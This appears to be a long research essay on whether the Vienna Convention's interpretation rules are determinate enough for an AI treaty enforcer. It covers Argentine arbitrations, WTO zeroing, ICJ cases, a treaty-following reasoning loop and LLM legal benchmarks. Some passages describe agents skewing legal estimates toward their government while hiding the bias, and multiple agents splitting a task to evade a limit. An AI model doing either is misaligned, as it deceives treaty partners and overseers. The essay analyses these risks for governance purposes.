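Martti Koskenniemi wrote in his 2006 study for the International Law Commission that it was hard to think of any approach to interpretation that Articles 31 and 32 would exclude. He had offered a deeper explanation in *From Apology to Utopia* (1989), arguing that lawyers defend a reading either as what the parties consented to or as what is reasonable. They cannot directly know what governments intended, so they infer consent from what a reasonable state would have meant. If someone challenges their idea of what is reasonable, they reply that states have consented to it.

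Klabbers (2025), in *Disagreement Reduced to Writing*, blames treaties as much as the rules when disputes remain unsettled. States often sign a text without agreeing on what it means, then continue the argument as a dispute about interpretation. The Vienna rules combine two rival approaches, one based on the text and the other on the treaty's purpose, so lawyers can use them to support "a wide array of different, even incompatible positions". In his view, stable meanings often come from institutions rather than from the rules. For example, the UN Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the Security Council's five permanent members, which seems to mean that all five must vote in favour. But the Council has long allowed them to abstain without blocking a decision, and the International Court of Justice approved this practice in 1971.

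*The Province of the Rules of Treaty Interpretation* (Bianchi and Zarbiyev, 2024) argues that lawyers use the rules to justify readings rather than to discover them. It illustrates this with *Golder v. United Kingdom* (1975), in which the British Home Secretary had refused to let a prisoner consult a solicitor about suing a prison officer. The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing in civil cases but does not expressly mention a right to bring a case. The European Court of Human Rights, relying on Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, held by nine votes to three that the right to a fair hearing implies a right to bring a case.

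Judge Gerald Fitzmaurice disagreed because he thought governments were unlikely to have accepted such a duty without writing it down. He described the two positions as parallel tracks that never meet, and thought the choice between them depended on an interpreter's attitude or frame of mind. He knew the rules well. Lekkas, Merkouris and Peat (2023), in *The Interpretative Practice of the International Court of Justice*, note that Waldock had named a 1957 article by Fitzmaurice as one of two sources for the draft articles on interpretation.

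Bianchi and Zarbiyev also borrow an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a teacher tells a pupil to keep adding two. The pupil takes this to mean adding two up to 1,000 and four after that, and so writes 1,000, 1,004, 1,008. Nothing in the instruction proves the pupil wrong, so people's agreement on what comes next must result from shared training and habit.

This argument applies equally to counting thirty days under Article 84(2), yet nobody disputes the date the Vienna Convention entered into force for Seychelles. International judges also share a training, and they still disagree about treaties. The missing weights are a more plausible explanation for disputes over treaties than anything about rules in general.

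None of these writers thinks every reading is equally good. Bianchi and Zarbiyev compare the rules to a grammar, and say that the profession's conventions about acceptable arguments keep interpretation from becoming "anything goes".

### The case for the rules

Some defenders of the rules claim more for them than others. Alexander Orakhelashvili, quoted by Bianchi and Zarbiyev, regards them as fixed rules that leave no free choice among methods. Linderfalk (2015) is more cautious. In *Is Treaty Interpretation an Art or a Science?*, he concedes that international law alone cannot always justify a reading, but he rejects the old saying that interpretation is an art, arguing that observers can often reconstruct a reading as a conclusion from stated premises within the framework of Articles 31 to 33.

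His earlier book, *On The Interpretation of Treaties* (2007), carries out this reconstruction in detail. Article 31 only names materials such as context, and Linderfalk spells out rules for using them, each based on an assumption about how the parties communicate. For example, an interpreter should reject a reading that makes some words redundant, on the assumption that the parties avoided redundant words. He then works out how the materials relate when they conflict.

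A programmer could do more with the presumption that no words in a treaty are redundant than with the Vienna Convention's articles themselves, because it allows arguments that anyone can check step by step. For example, suppose another clause of the grid treaty forbids agents to "infiltrate or map" hospital networks. If infiltrating a network already included mapping it, the words "or map" would be redundant, so "infiltrate" excludes mapping there, and presumably in the clause on power grids as well.

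The assumption about redundancy is the weak point, because drafters sometimes repeat themselves to be safe. Lekkas and colleagues note that another legal maxim, *ex abundante cautela*, can justify treating words as redundant. An interpreter must still decide which assumption fits the hospital clause. Linderfalk does not promise a unique answer in every case. Linderfalk's final chapter places international law between radical scepticism and the belief that every legal question has one right answer.

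Many practitioners would defend the rules without reconstructing them. According to *Article 31 General rule of interpretation*, the articles identify what an interpreter should consider and try to assess its relative weight, but do not prescribe the process of interpretation. The International Law Commission deliberately avoided an elaborate code. On this view, the sceptics fault the rules for not doing something they were never meant to do. The rules discipline judges by making them account publicly for the text, context and purpose, so critics can see what a judgment leaves out. Djeffal, in *How Post-Positivism Sheds Light on Treaty Interpretation*, likewise thinks the rule's function is to justify readings, and that this fits international practice.

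Klabbers concludes that "Interpretation is not a matter for algorithms". He says that good interpretation depends on sound judgment, and compares interpreters to pianists, some of whom simply play Mozart better than others. This is a strong objection to a machine that works only by written rules of interpretation, but a weaker one to a language model, which might acquire something like judgment from examples, much as a pianist does. However, two governments would have more trouble checking a machine's judgment than its arithmetic.

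The practitioners and the sceptics agree that the rules structure how interpreters justify a reading of a treaty. They disagree about whether having to justify it this way affects which reading wins, and the answer depends on what tribunals do.

### One crisis and five tribunals

Argentina's financial collapse in 2001 and 2002 provided something close to an experiment on whether the rules settle disputed cases. During the 1990s, American companies had invested in the country's privatised gas industry under regulations that set tariffs in dollars. In January 2002 the government ended the peso's one-to-one link with the dollar, converted the tariffs into pesos at the old rate and froze them. The peso soon lost about two-thirds of its value.

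Four of the investors in the table below held stakes in gas companies, and Continental Casualty owned an insurer. All five sued under the 1991 investment treaty between Argentina and the United States. Under Article XI, the treaty does not preclude measures "necessary" to maintain public order or to protect a party's "essential security interests". Argentina relied on this clause in each case.

| Case | How the tribunal read Article XI | Result | Later annulment decision |
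|---|---|---|---|
| *CMS* (2005) | Together with the customary conditions for necessity | Argentina liable | Committee criticised this reading but left the result standing (2007) |
| *LG&E* (2006) | On its own terms, with custom as support | Argentina excused for about seventeen months | None |
| *Enron* (2007) | Together with the customary conditions | Argentina liable | Committee annulled the findings on necessity (2010) |
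| *Sempra* (2007) | Together with the customary conditions | Argentina liable | Committee annulled the whole award (2010) |
| *Continental Casualty* (2008) | On its own terms, using WTO law on "necessary" | Argentina excused for most measures | Committee upheld the award (2011) |

The tribunals disagreed mainly about the role of a rule outside the treaty. Customary law excuses a state that breaches an obligation out of necessity, but only if the breach was the "only way" to protect an essential interest and the state had not contributed to the emergency. The *CMS*, *Enron* and *Sempra* tribunals applied those conditions to Article XI, and Argentina failed them because other policies had been available and its own had helped cause the crisis. The *Continental Casualty* tribunal looked to trade law instead, where the main issue is whether a reasonable alternative was available.

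The *Enron* tribunal also considered the treaty's purpose. It reasoned that an investment treaty is meant to protect investors in hard times, so interpreters should read its exceptions narrowly. The tribunals judged the facts differently too. The *CMS* tribunal thought the crisis was severe but short of total collapse, while the *LG&E* tribunal thought it was bad enough to justify immediate action. Klabbers argues that a different understanding of the facts often decides a case before anyone interprets the treaty. An enforcer that read Article XI perfectly would still have had to decide how bad the crisis was.

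The three awards against Argentina are not fully independent, because Francisco Orrego Vicuña presided over all three tribunals. But two members of the *LG&E* tribunal also sat on tribunals that rejected Argentina's defence, Francisco Rezek in *CMS* and Albert Jan van den Berg in *Enron*, and neither published a dissent. They may have changed their minds, heard different evidence or compromised with colleagues, but differences in competence cannot explain why the same people signed opposite results.

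The annulment decisions complicate the sceptics' case because they suggest that some of the tribunals were simply wrong. The *CMS* committee explained that a measure covered by Article XI does not breach the treaty, whereas the customary rule excuses a breach. It called merging the two a manifest error of law. A committee can annul an award only on limited grounds, such as a tribunal's manifest excess of its powers, and the *CMS* committee thought this error fell outside them. The *Sempra* committee treated much the same error as a failure to apply the treaty and annulled the award.

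The apparent branch point was therefore partly a mistake, but correcting the mistake did not produce agreement. In *El Paso v. Argentina* (2011), another tribunal kept the treaty clause and the customary defence separate, as the *CMS* committee had done. The tribunal's majority then used Article 31(3)(c) to bring back the condition that a state must not have contributed to its own crisis, and rejected Argentina's defence.

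The tribunals did agree on one disputed point of interpretation. All five in the table rejected Argentina's argument that Article XI let each government decide for itself which measures were necessary. Several pointed out that states that want such freedom usually write it into the treaty.

### A treaty that expects several answers

Governments have accepted in at least one treaty that the Vienna rules might not produce a single answer. Under Article 17.6(ii) of the WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement, a panel must use the customary rules of interpretation, which in practice means Articles 31 to 33. If the panel finds that a provision "admits of more than one permissible interpretation", it must uphold a national authority's measure that rests on one of them. The Appellate Body acknowledged in *US–Hot-Rolled Steel* (2001) that this requirement presupposes the Vienna rules can leave at least two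 permissible readings.

The clause is useful evidence of what governments thought possible, but it is not a neutral theory of interpretation, because the United States had pressed for it to protect its own anti-dumping decisions from WTO panels.

The clause mattered most in a long dispute over a practice called zeroing. A company dumps a product when it charges less for exports than it charges at home. Suppose the home price is $100 and the company exports three items, at $80, $100 and $120. Its export prices average $100, so on average it is not dumping. An authority that uses zeroing counts the $20 shortfall on the cheapest item but treats the $20 surplus on the most expensive as zero. It finds $20 of dumping on $300 of exports, or nearly 7 per cent.

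The agreement does not mention zeroing. The United States argued that an authority could calculate dumping sale by sale. Exporting countries replied that dumping concerns a product as a whole, so an authority must count every sale. In 2005, 2006 and 2007, panels accepted that the United States could use zeroing when it periodically reassessed duties, but the Appellate Body reversed them each time.

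In *US–Continued Zeroing* (2009), the Appellate Body explained why Article 17.6(ii) had not helped the United States. It accepted that the Vienna rules could leave a range of meanings, but said that they "cannot contemplate interpretations with mutually contradictory results". This left the clause with little effect, because authorities need its protection precisely when one reading permits a measure and another prohibits it.

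One member of the Appellate Body, writing anonymously, was more candid and conceded that both sides had arguments of substance, but thought that in adjudication "there must be an end to every great debate". On this account, the argument ended because the Appellate Body had the authority to end it, not because Articles 31 to 33 settled it.

In April 2019, a panel disagreed with the Appellate Body about one use of zeroing. The debate continued after the Appellate Body stopped functioning that December, when it no longer had enough members to hear appeals. In 2022, arbitrators who stood in for it in a case about Colombian duties on frozen fries disagreed with its view of Article 17.6(ii). They accepted that interpreters could apply the Vienna rules in good faith and still reach different conclusions.

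### How consistently the World Court applies the rules

A permanent court ought to be more consistent than investment tribunals, which are temporary, or trade panels, which change from case to case. Lekkas and colleagues found that in its first seventy-five years, the International Court of Justice cited Articles 31 to 33 in more than thirty decisions and opinions, and its judges cited them in more than sixty-five individual opinions.

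The Court normally explains its reasoning in terms of those articles, and in most cases considers ordinary meaning before context and purpose. But in *Somalia v. Kenya* (2017), it said it could not determine what a paragraph meant without first analysing the context and the purpose. Lekkas and colleagues conclude that the importance of each element varies from case to case, and that the Court rejects a "mechanistic approach". They also observe that the Court rarely explains how it found an ordinary meaning. It usually repeats the treaty's words and states what they mean. A model trained on its judgments could learn to write such statements without learning how to work out the meaning.

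Two cases show how much the Court's treatment of outside rules can vary. In *Oil Platforms*, the Court applied the law on the use of force to a clause that did not mention it. In a 2018 case, Equatorial Guinea, whose vice-president France had prosecuted for corruption, relied on a treaty against organised crime. The treaty required parties to respect the "sovereign equality" of states. The Court accepted that the customary rules on state immunity derive from that principle, but held that the treaty did not incorporate them.

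Lekkas and colleagues think an outside observer may find these decisions hard to reconcile. They suspect the Court wanted to stop governments from using Article 31(3)(c) to get around limits on its jurisdiction. That may be a good reason, but it does not come from Articles 31 to 33.

The judges have also disagreed about how far a single principle can settle a treaty's meaning. The UN convention against racial discrimination lets a state bring a dispute that "is not settled by negotiation". In *Georgia v. Russia* (2011), the Court held that Georgia first had to try negotiating, because the phrase would otherwise have no effect. Five judges dissented jointly, saying that this principle of effectiveness was important but was not enough by itself. In *Qatar v. United Arab Emirates* (2021), the Court held that "national origin" in the same convention does not cover current nationality, although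 the expert committee that supervises the convention had taken the opposite view.

But the rules can produce near-unanimity in a bitter dispute. In 2017 a Pakistani military court sentenced Kulbhushan Jadhav, an Indian national, to death for espionage. Pakistan had not let Indian officials visit him, and it argued that the treaty on consular relations did not protect suspected spies. In *Jadhav* (2019), the Court found no such exception in the text and thought that such an exception would defeat the treaty's purpose. It then checked the preparatory work, which confirmed its reading. The Court ruled against Pakistan on this point by fifteen votes to one, and the dissenter was the judge Pakistan had appointed for the case.

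Published judgments cannot show whether the rules led the judges to these results or only helped to explain them afterwards. Researchers cannot ask the same judges to decide *Jadhav* again without Article 31, but they could run an AI enforcer on the same dispute with and without instructions to follow the rules. However, a model that had learned the rules in training might apply them even without those instructions.

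### Treaty questions that never reach a court

All of this evidence comes from litigation, which is a poor sample of how treaties work. Governments that can predict a result have less reason to litigate, so the cases that reach a tribunal tend to be close ones. George Priest and Benjamin Klein made this general argument in a 1984 study of American lawsuits. Pellet, in *Canons of Interpretation under the Vienna Convention*, quotes a reminder that interpretation is also "part of the everyday work of Foreign Ministries". Officials approve visas, exempt diplomats from tax and let ships pass, usually without anyone disputing what a treaty means.

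This objection refutes any claim that treaties are generally indeterminate. An enforcer reading the grid treaty's logs would find many easy cases. An agent that translates a textbook clearly hasn't infiltrated the network, and one that steals an administrator's password and takes control of a substation has infiltrated it in every sense of the word.

But the objection is a better defence of treaties than of the Vienna rules. Easy cases may be easy because the words are clear and officials have settled habits, in which case Articles 31 to 33 contribute little. Better evidence for the rules would come from disputes in which the parties sincerely disagreed at first and applying the rules led them to agree. *Jadhav* comes close, but agreement among the judges does not show that Pakistan agreed. Foreign ministries may settle many disputes in this way, but they seldom publish the correspondence.

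An AI enforcer would also face a different mix of cases than a foreign ministry does. A government could tell its agents to gather as much intelligence as the treaty allows. Those agents would work close to the limits of the prohibition, where its meaning is least clear, and could test thousands of variations a day. Even if one action in a thousand raised a real doubt, an enforcer that reviewed a million actions a day would face a thousand hard cases each day. Governments can ignore many such questions, but the enforcer would have to decide whether to act on each one.

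### Which premises survive

The rules mostly do not assign weights to the different elements of interpretation. There are exceptions, such as Article 31(4), which gives priority to an established special meaning. But when ordinary meaning, purpose and outside law conflict, neither Linderfalk's reconstruction of the rules nor the practice of the International Court of Justice provides weights that other interpreters have to accept.

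Some inputs to treaty interpretation, such as votes and lists of parties, are matters of record, so the claim that every element calls for evaluation is too broad. Evaluation begins when an interpreter decides what those facts show about the meaning of a clause.

Competent interpreters will not necessarily disagree, because the lack of assigned weights matters only when the elements of interpretation conflict. In *Jadhav*, the text, the purpose and the preparatory work all supported the same reading. In the Argentine cases the elements conflicted, and experienced arbitrators disagreed. Some of them had made mistakes, but *El Paso* shows that interpreters can still face a real choice after a mistake is corrected.

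The sceptics' conclusion is therefore too strong for treaties in general. The rules helped to decide *Jadhav* and gave the Argentine tribunals common grounds for rejecting one of the government's arguments. But the conclusion does hold when the permitted materials support different answers. In the dispute over mapping the power grid, for example, the narrow sense of "infiltrate" and the treaty's preamble support opposite answers.

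## The rules written out as steps for an AI enforcer

When the permitted materials support different answers, an AI still has to decide whether to act. The reasoning loop in *Treaty-Following AI* would take an agent from a treaty's text to that decision. Maas and Olasunkanmi designed it for a state's own agents, so some of the steps would have to change for an enforcer.

### The reasoning loop

The loop has five steps, which the agent would work through in writing:

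1. Spot the issue. The agent checks whether its goal is plainly unlawful, and whether its plan for reaching a lawful goal might breach the treaty.
2. Find the provision. It identifies a clause that the plan might breach and considers the plausible readings, using whatever method of interpretation applies.
3. Rank the readings. If the text alone is unclear, the agent may consult other international law or the rulings of a tribunal attached to the treaty before it puts the readings in order.
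4. Compare the risk. It estimates how likely the conduct is to be a breach, and checks whether that likelihood is within "acceptable legal risk".
5. Act or refuse. If the risk is too high, the agent refuses and may suggest another plan. Otherwise it goes ahead, or turns to ordinary questions of cost and benefit.

Running every step for every action would take a lot of computation. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that an agent could use something like a person's legal intuition to decide which questions to analyze. It could also reuse other agents' stored reasoning about similar situations, which would make agents more consistent but could spread one agent's mistake to all the others.

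They also mention debates or votes among several agents. Voting would even out random differences between answers. Debate is riskier because, in experiments they cite, models often abandoned correct answers after reading their peers' reasoning, even when the more competent models were in the majority.

### A threshold the Convention does not contain

The agent would apply the Vienna rules in the second and third steps, but those rules don't cover the fourth. Articles 31 to 33 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969* govern how to interpret a treaty, but they don't specify how confident a government must be in an interpretation before acting on it. Article 26 makes a treaty binding on its parties and requires them to perform it in good faith. It doesn't allow for an acceptable risk of breach, so a government that accepts a 10 per cent risk and turns out to be wrong has still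 broken the treaty.

Governments already take such risks. A ministry's lawyers advise that a plan is probably lawful, and a minister decides whether that is good enough. The loop replaces the minister's judgment with a limit that someone must set in advance. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that the parties could define this limit in the treaty or another text, or a tribunal could develop it in its rulings.

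Setting this limit is a different decision from choosing how to interpret the treaty. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, list the interpretive method and the level of assurance separately among the choices designers have to make. Suppose two agents agree completely about the treaty and both put the chance of a breach at 20 per cent. An agent with a limit of 5 per cent will refuse, while one with a limit of 25 per cent will go ahead. A low limit can also hide disagreement, because agents that estimate the risk at 20 and 60 per cent will both refuse if the limit is 5 per cent.

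In an earlier proposal, *Law-Following AI 1*, the agent would refuse a clearly illegal action. If an action was only possibly illegal, the agent would get a legal opinion on the likely consequences and weigh them against the benefit to the person it served. A government's agent could then breach a treaty whenever the gain was large enough. Maas and Olasunkanmi want the agent to consider whether an action is lawful, rather than the consequences of a breach for its government. In their loop, the agent weighs benefits and drawbacks only after the action has passed the risk test.

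How strict to make the test is a policy choice. *Law-Following AI*, the 2025 proposal that Maas and Olasunkanmi built on, calls for agents that "rigorously" obey their legal duties. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, think this should probably not mean perfect obedience, at least for many laws. They note that people resent perfect enforcement even of traffic laws they approve of, and that an autonomous weapon that wrongly refused to attack a lawful target could endanger the troops relying on it. The traffic comparison seems to fit a treaty between rivals less well, because each may see a small breach by the other as the start of a larger one.

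Small risks also add up. If an agent takes a thousand actions, each with a 4 per cent chance of being a breach, its government should expect about forty breaches, even though every action is within a 5 per cent limit.

It is not obvious what these percentages would measure. A weather forecaster who often gives a 40 per cent chance of rain can check how often it rained on those days. Within a country, an agent could predict what a court would decide, which O'Keefe and colleagues discuss as one way to judge whether an action is legal. But if no court can rule on a treaty, nobody can check the prediction. The 40 per cent might then mean that two lawyers in five would find a breach, or it might only reflect the model's uncertainty. The loop also has no separate outcome for cases where the law provides no answer. The agent would assign such a case a probability and compare it with the limit like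 any other.

An agent that refuses to act whenever the risk of breach exceeds 5 per cent is being careful about its own government's obligations. An enforcer that cut off computing power at the same threshold would be wrong in about nineteen out of twenty cases just above it. It would need something closer to a standard of proof, perhaps 90 per cent. A great deal of conduct would fall between 5 and 90 per cent, where a careful agent should refuse but an enforcer should not intervene.

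### Reasoning and access controls

Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, object to the loop's basic design. They think Maas and Olasunkanmi mistake a model's text prediction for legal deliberation. In their view, an agent that polices its actions through its own written reasoning is under no structural constraint, and its designers are only hoping that it will write a refusal at the right moment. Osmond and Jego would instead use access controls and sandboxing, which keep an agent from reaching forbidden systems whatever it writes.

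A written refusal doesn't physically prevent anything, so if a treaty bans agents from certain machines, withholding the passwords is safer than asking the agents to think about the ban. But access controls can only carry out an interpretation that somebody has already adopted. Suppose a treaty limits the number of operations in a training run. A data centre could install a meter that stops each run at the limit, but its engineers would first have to decide whether the meter resets when a developer begins a new phase of training.

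Whether models give reliable answers matters more than whether they really deliberate. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought that, after a few years of research, developers could probably design the AI systems of the time to refuse to violate international agreements. But they warned that this might be extremely difficult with more capable systems. If so, governments will most need hard limits on the agents that produce the most convincing legal reasoning.

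### One clause and two readings

The meter problem arises under the following clause, which is invented, as are the three states that have agreed to it:

> No Party shall permit a training run using more than 10^26 operations.

An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and 10^26 is a one followed by twenty-six zeros. A developer in one of the three states uses 0.8×10^26 operations to pre-train a language model, the first phase, in which the model learns to predict text. It then uses 0.4×10^26 on the same model in reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training reinforces whatever scored well. Each phase is under the limit, but together they use 1.2×10^26 operations.

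The preamble states two purposes: slowing the most capable systems and protecting civilian research. Two of the three parties have reported such phases separately, and the third has said nothing. During the negotiations, one government proposed adding the word "cumulative", then withdrew the proposal without giving reasons.

Two interpreters could diverge at five branch points:

| Branch point | Interpreter who finds a breach | Interpreter who finds no breach |
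|---|---|---|
| Whose usage counts? | Regulators', if they use "run" for all the training that produces a model | Engineers', if they call each phase a run |
| Which purpose matters more? | Slowing the most capable systems, because both phases can add capability | Protecting civilian research, because a broad limit would restrict more of it |
| What does the silence mean? | Nothing, so the two parties' reports do not establish agreement among all three | Acceptance, because a party that disagreed would have objected |
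| Is the text ambiguous? | No, so the negotiating record can only confirm its meaning | Yes, so the record can help determine its meaning |
| What does the withdrawal show? | The government decided that the word was unnecessary | The parties did not agree to add phases together |
| Result | One run of 1.2×10^26, over the limit | Two runs of 0.8×10^26 and 0.4×10^26, both under it |

Better evidence of usage might not settle the first branch point. Scher and Thiergart equate preventing large training runs with keeping "total training compute" below an agreed threshold, which favours adding the phases together. In the same passage, they say they chose this goal partly because the size of a pre-training run is sometimes a proxy for risk. An interpreter who relied on that explanation might count only pre-training, which would let the developer use unlimited reinforcement learning. Scher and Thiergart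 add that international agreements may eventually have to focus on later stages of training.

Rules of grammar and style do not settle it either. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adapts the maxims that American judges use for statutes into strategies for AI systems applying written principles. One is the presumption against redundant words. The drafters could have limited the operations used to train a model without mentioning a "run", so the word presumably adds something, which favours counting each phase separately. Another is to interpret the text as a whole, which means considering the preamble's conflicting purposes again. Drafters can state a counting rule when they want one. For example, *Article II* of the draft AI treaty from If Anyone Builds It calculates the capacity of a group of chips by adding up the capacity of each chip.

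The meaning of the third party's silence depends on why the other two reported the phases separately. If the reporting form had a line for each phase, the two may just have been filling in the form, and the third party would have had nothing to object to. The withdrawal of "cumulative" is weak evidence for either side, because the government that proposed the word may have thought it redundant, lost the argument or traded it for something else.

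The interpreter who finds a breach can also argue that, if every phase starts a new count, a developer could divide its training into ten phases of 0.9×10^26 operations and use nine times the limit without a breach. This argument is hard to answer. The other interpreter could reply that a phase is a separate run only if it uses a different method, as reinforcement learning does. That distinction is reasonable, but the interpreter would have to add it to the clause, which does not mention methods.

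The loop could also miss the problem. If one agent manages pre-training and another reinforcement learning, each can correctly report that its own phase is under the limit. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn of cases like this, where several agents each consider their own part of a task lawful although the combined result is not.

### Agreeing on the path and agreeing on the answer

If two interpreters have a 90 per cent chance of making the same choice at each of the five branch points, and the choices are independent, they have about a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of agreeing on all five. The 90 per cent figure is only an assumption, used here to illustrate how quickly small differences accumulate.

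The two interpreters would agree on the answer more often than that, because different paths can lead to the same result. For example, an interpreter could treat the third party's silence as acceptance and still find a breach because of the text and the first purpose. The rate of agreement depends on how the choices combine:

- If usage alone decided the case, the two interpreters would agree on the answer 90 per cent of the time.
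- If each choice were equally likely to favour either side, and each interpreter adopted the answer favoured by at least three of the five choices, they would agree about 84 per cent of the time.

Under these assumptions, agreement on the answer is at least 59 per cent if interpreters who make the same five choices always reach the same result.

The choices are probably not independent, though. An interpreter who cares most about slowing capable systems may also be more likely to think "cumulative" was redundant. If two interpreters who agree at one branch point are more likely to agree at the next, they will take the same path more than 59 per cent of the time.

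### A run that raises no doubt

Suppose a developer uses 3×10^26 operations, three times the limit, in a single phase. Engineers and regulators would both call this one run. None of the five choices could change the answer. Protecting civilian research is still one of the treaty's purposes, but an interpreter cannot use a purpose to replace the number in the clause. The loop would have almost nothing to rank in its third step, and the risk of breach would exceed any sensible threshold.

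The enforcer would still need an accurate count. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which data centres keep a registry of what their chips have done, and inspectors check it by rerunning some of the declared work. A run counted at 3×10^26 would be lawful only if the count were three times too high. Even if the phases count together, a run with a total of 1.2×10^26 would be lawful if the count were just 20 per cent too high.

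*Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) shows how measurement errors can lead to legal errors. In its experiments, an automated reasoner applied written rules to agents that handled a cube, taking only about 17 milliseconds per decision. One rule required an agent to act if the cube was in a forbidden cell. The reasoner applied that rule to one agent 129 times, but in 68 of those cases the system had misjudged where the cube was. For a different rule, changing how the researchers measured compliance altered an agent's score by up to 32.3 per cent on the same episodes.

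The study dealt with location errors by adding a margin around the space an agent was treated as occupying. A treaty-following agent could similarly stop its training at 0.9×10^26 operations in case its count was too low. But an enforcer that imposed this margin on other people's agents would be lowering the limit the parties had agreed to.

### The best reading and a defensible one

The developer's government would prefer its agent to find no breach at 1.2×10^26. Maas and Olasunkanmi expect states to want agents that favour a reading that suits them if it is defensible, even if a neutral judge would think another better.

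Suppose an agent with a 5 per cent risk limit thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the phases count together. A competent lawyer could still defend counting them separately, but the agent could not act on that reading, because by its own estimate the conduct is probably a breach. To go ahead, its government would have to raise the limit or get a lower estimate. The other parties would notice a change to a limit written into the treaty, but they might not notice a biased estimate. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that an agent might adopt strained readings, or assume unlikely facts, because these suit the government it serves. Its written reasoning might not reveal the bias.

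A neutral enforcer can't favour one government in this way. If it adopted the best reading, it would penalise the developer's state on a judgment held with only 60 per cent confidence. It could instead act only when no defensible reading permits the conduct. It would then stop the run of 3×10^26 and allow the one of 1.2×10^26. WTO members accepted a similar rule when they required panels to uphold anti-dumping measures that rest on a permissible interpretation.

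This rule gives every party the same benefit of the doubt, but some may gain more from it than others. If only one of the three states has a developer near the limit, that state gains from every doubtful case. The other two face a more capable system than they may have thought the treaty allowed.

The enforcer could also pause the training when the combined total reached 10^26, halfway through the reinforcement learning, and ask the parties to decide. But during the pause, it would be enforcing the reading that adds the phases together.

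## How language models have handled questions of international law

An enforcer would be acting on a language model's ranking of the two readings whether it paused the training or let it continue. Researchers have tested how well models do such work, but the tests measure different abilities: writing a persuasive argument, reaching an answer that experts accept, giving the same answer when somebody rewords the question, and actually using the method the model describes. A model that is good at one of these may not be good at the others. Most of the tests also used models that newer ones have surpassed, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

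### Arguments that persuade

In the Philip C. Jessup competition, teams of law students argue an invented dispute before a mock International Court of Justice and write memorials (written arguments) for both sides. ILSA, the students' association that runs the competition, engaged two researchers in 2024 to test leading models (*From Bench Briefs to Bots*, 2025). In *GenAI as an International Lawyer*, Charlotin and Ridi (2025) had Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o write ten memorials with minimal human intervention. The competition's judges scored them without knowing that machines had written them. The memorials consistently earned average to superior scores, and some came close to a perfect mark, but the judges also found factual errors, invented citations and superficial analysis.

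The invented citations reflect the limits of those two models, and a newer model with access to a legal database should produce fewer. The finding that memorials with such faults still earned respectable scores is less likely to become outdated. Moot judges assess how well a team argues its assigned side, so a high score does not mean that side was right.

ASIL's *Large Language Models and the Treaty Interpretation Game* describes an experiment on persuasion that Jack Nelson published in 2023. A spacecraft carrying tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive extreme conditions in a dormant state, had crashed on the Moon, and Nelson asked ChatGPT whether they were "harmful contamination" under Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty. When the prompt told ChatGPT to interpret the treaty as an international lawyer, it produced a competent but unremarkable analysis. When the prompt described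 a game in which the principles of the Vienna Convention were cards to play before an audience of judges, its interpretation was substantially more persuasive.

This was a single case. The game presented the Vienna rules as moves to make and had the model try to win over an audience, and either change could explain the improvement. ChatGPT might also have argued equally well for the opposite answer with the same cards.

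A model that can write an equally convincing opinion for either meaning of "infiltrate" could be a worse enforcer, because the losing government couldn't tell from the opinion whether the reading was sound. Engineers could test this by having the model choose a meaning without being assigned a side, then having it defend each meaning and asking lawyers to guess which one it had chosen. If the lawyers did no better than chance, the enforcer's published reasons would be nearly worthless as a check on its rulings.

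### Answers that experts accept

Deeks and Hollis (2025), in *Large Language Models and International Law*, asked ChatGPT about two treaty terms that courts had interpreted. ChatGPT interpreted "national origin" in the racial discrimination convention as the International Court of Justice had in *Qatar v. United Arab Emirates*, but did not cite the case. The other term was "accident" in the Warsaw Convention, which makes airlines liable for some injuries and deaths. In 2004 the US Supreme Court held that the word covered a crew's refusal to help a passenger whose medical condition got worse during the flight. ChatGPT replied that neither the average person nor the treaty's parties would have understood "accident" to cover a flight attendant's failure to act.

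ChatGPT's first answer agreed with the court, but it may have come from commentary on the case in the model's training data. Its second answer contradicted a Supreme Court decision from which two justices dissented. Neither exchange shows much about how well the model interprets a treaty that no court has considered.

*WARBENCH* (March 2026), a larger test, covers the law of armed conflict, much of which is in treaties. It gave a range of models 136 military scenarios and scored their answers for compliance with the law. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 92.0 per cent, and a small version of Llama scored 31.0 per cent. Disproportionate force accounted for 38 per cent of all violations, and targeting protected sites for another 27 per cent. Even the advanced models sometimes misjudged proportionality when several tactical aims competed.

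The rule on proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, but it gives no formula for weighing the two. Competent military lawyers can disagree about such cases, so some of the models' answers marked as errors may be defensible. The scores also leave out refusals. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.0 per cent on the questions it answered but refused 10.3 per cent of them all, and an enforcer could not decline that share of its cases.

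### A war-crimes appeal

The most careful comparison of language models with human judges was based on the prosecution of Momčilo Perišić, who led the Yugoslav army's general staff and had supported Bosnian Serb forces that attacked civilians. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted him in 2011, but its Appeals Chamber reversed the conviction in 2013 because the prosecution had not proved that his help was "specifically directed" towards the forces' crimes. The legal question was whether the tribunal's statute required such proof.

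Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn turned this appeal into an experiment with 31 US federal judges. Some judges received a precedent that required specific direction, and others one that did not. The defendant was described either as a man who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or as one who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. His character had no legal relevance to the appeal, but the judges were more likely to uphold the conviction of the unrepentant man. The precedent had no statistically significant effect on their decisions.

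In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same appeal to a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, running each of the four combinations of precedent and defendant's character 25 times. The model upheld 49 of 50 convictions when precedent supported them, and about three-quarters when precedent favoured reversal. The defendant's character made no significant difference. Both results resembled those of 91 law students in an earlier version of the experiment.

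Posner and Saran call the model competent but formalistic. They argue that because it decided like a student, it must be a worse judge than the professionals, unless students are better judges too. This doesn't follow, because the experiment compared how the groups responded to two factors in one case, and students could be worse than judges in many other ways. Two rival governments would also probably prefer an enforcer that ignored how likeable each side's officials were.

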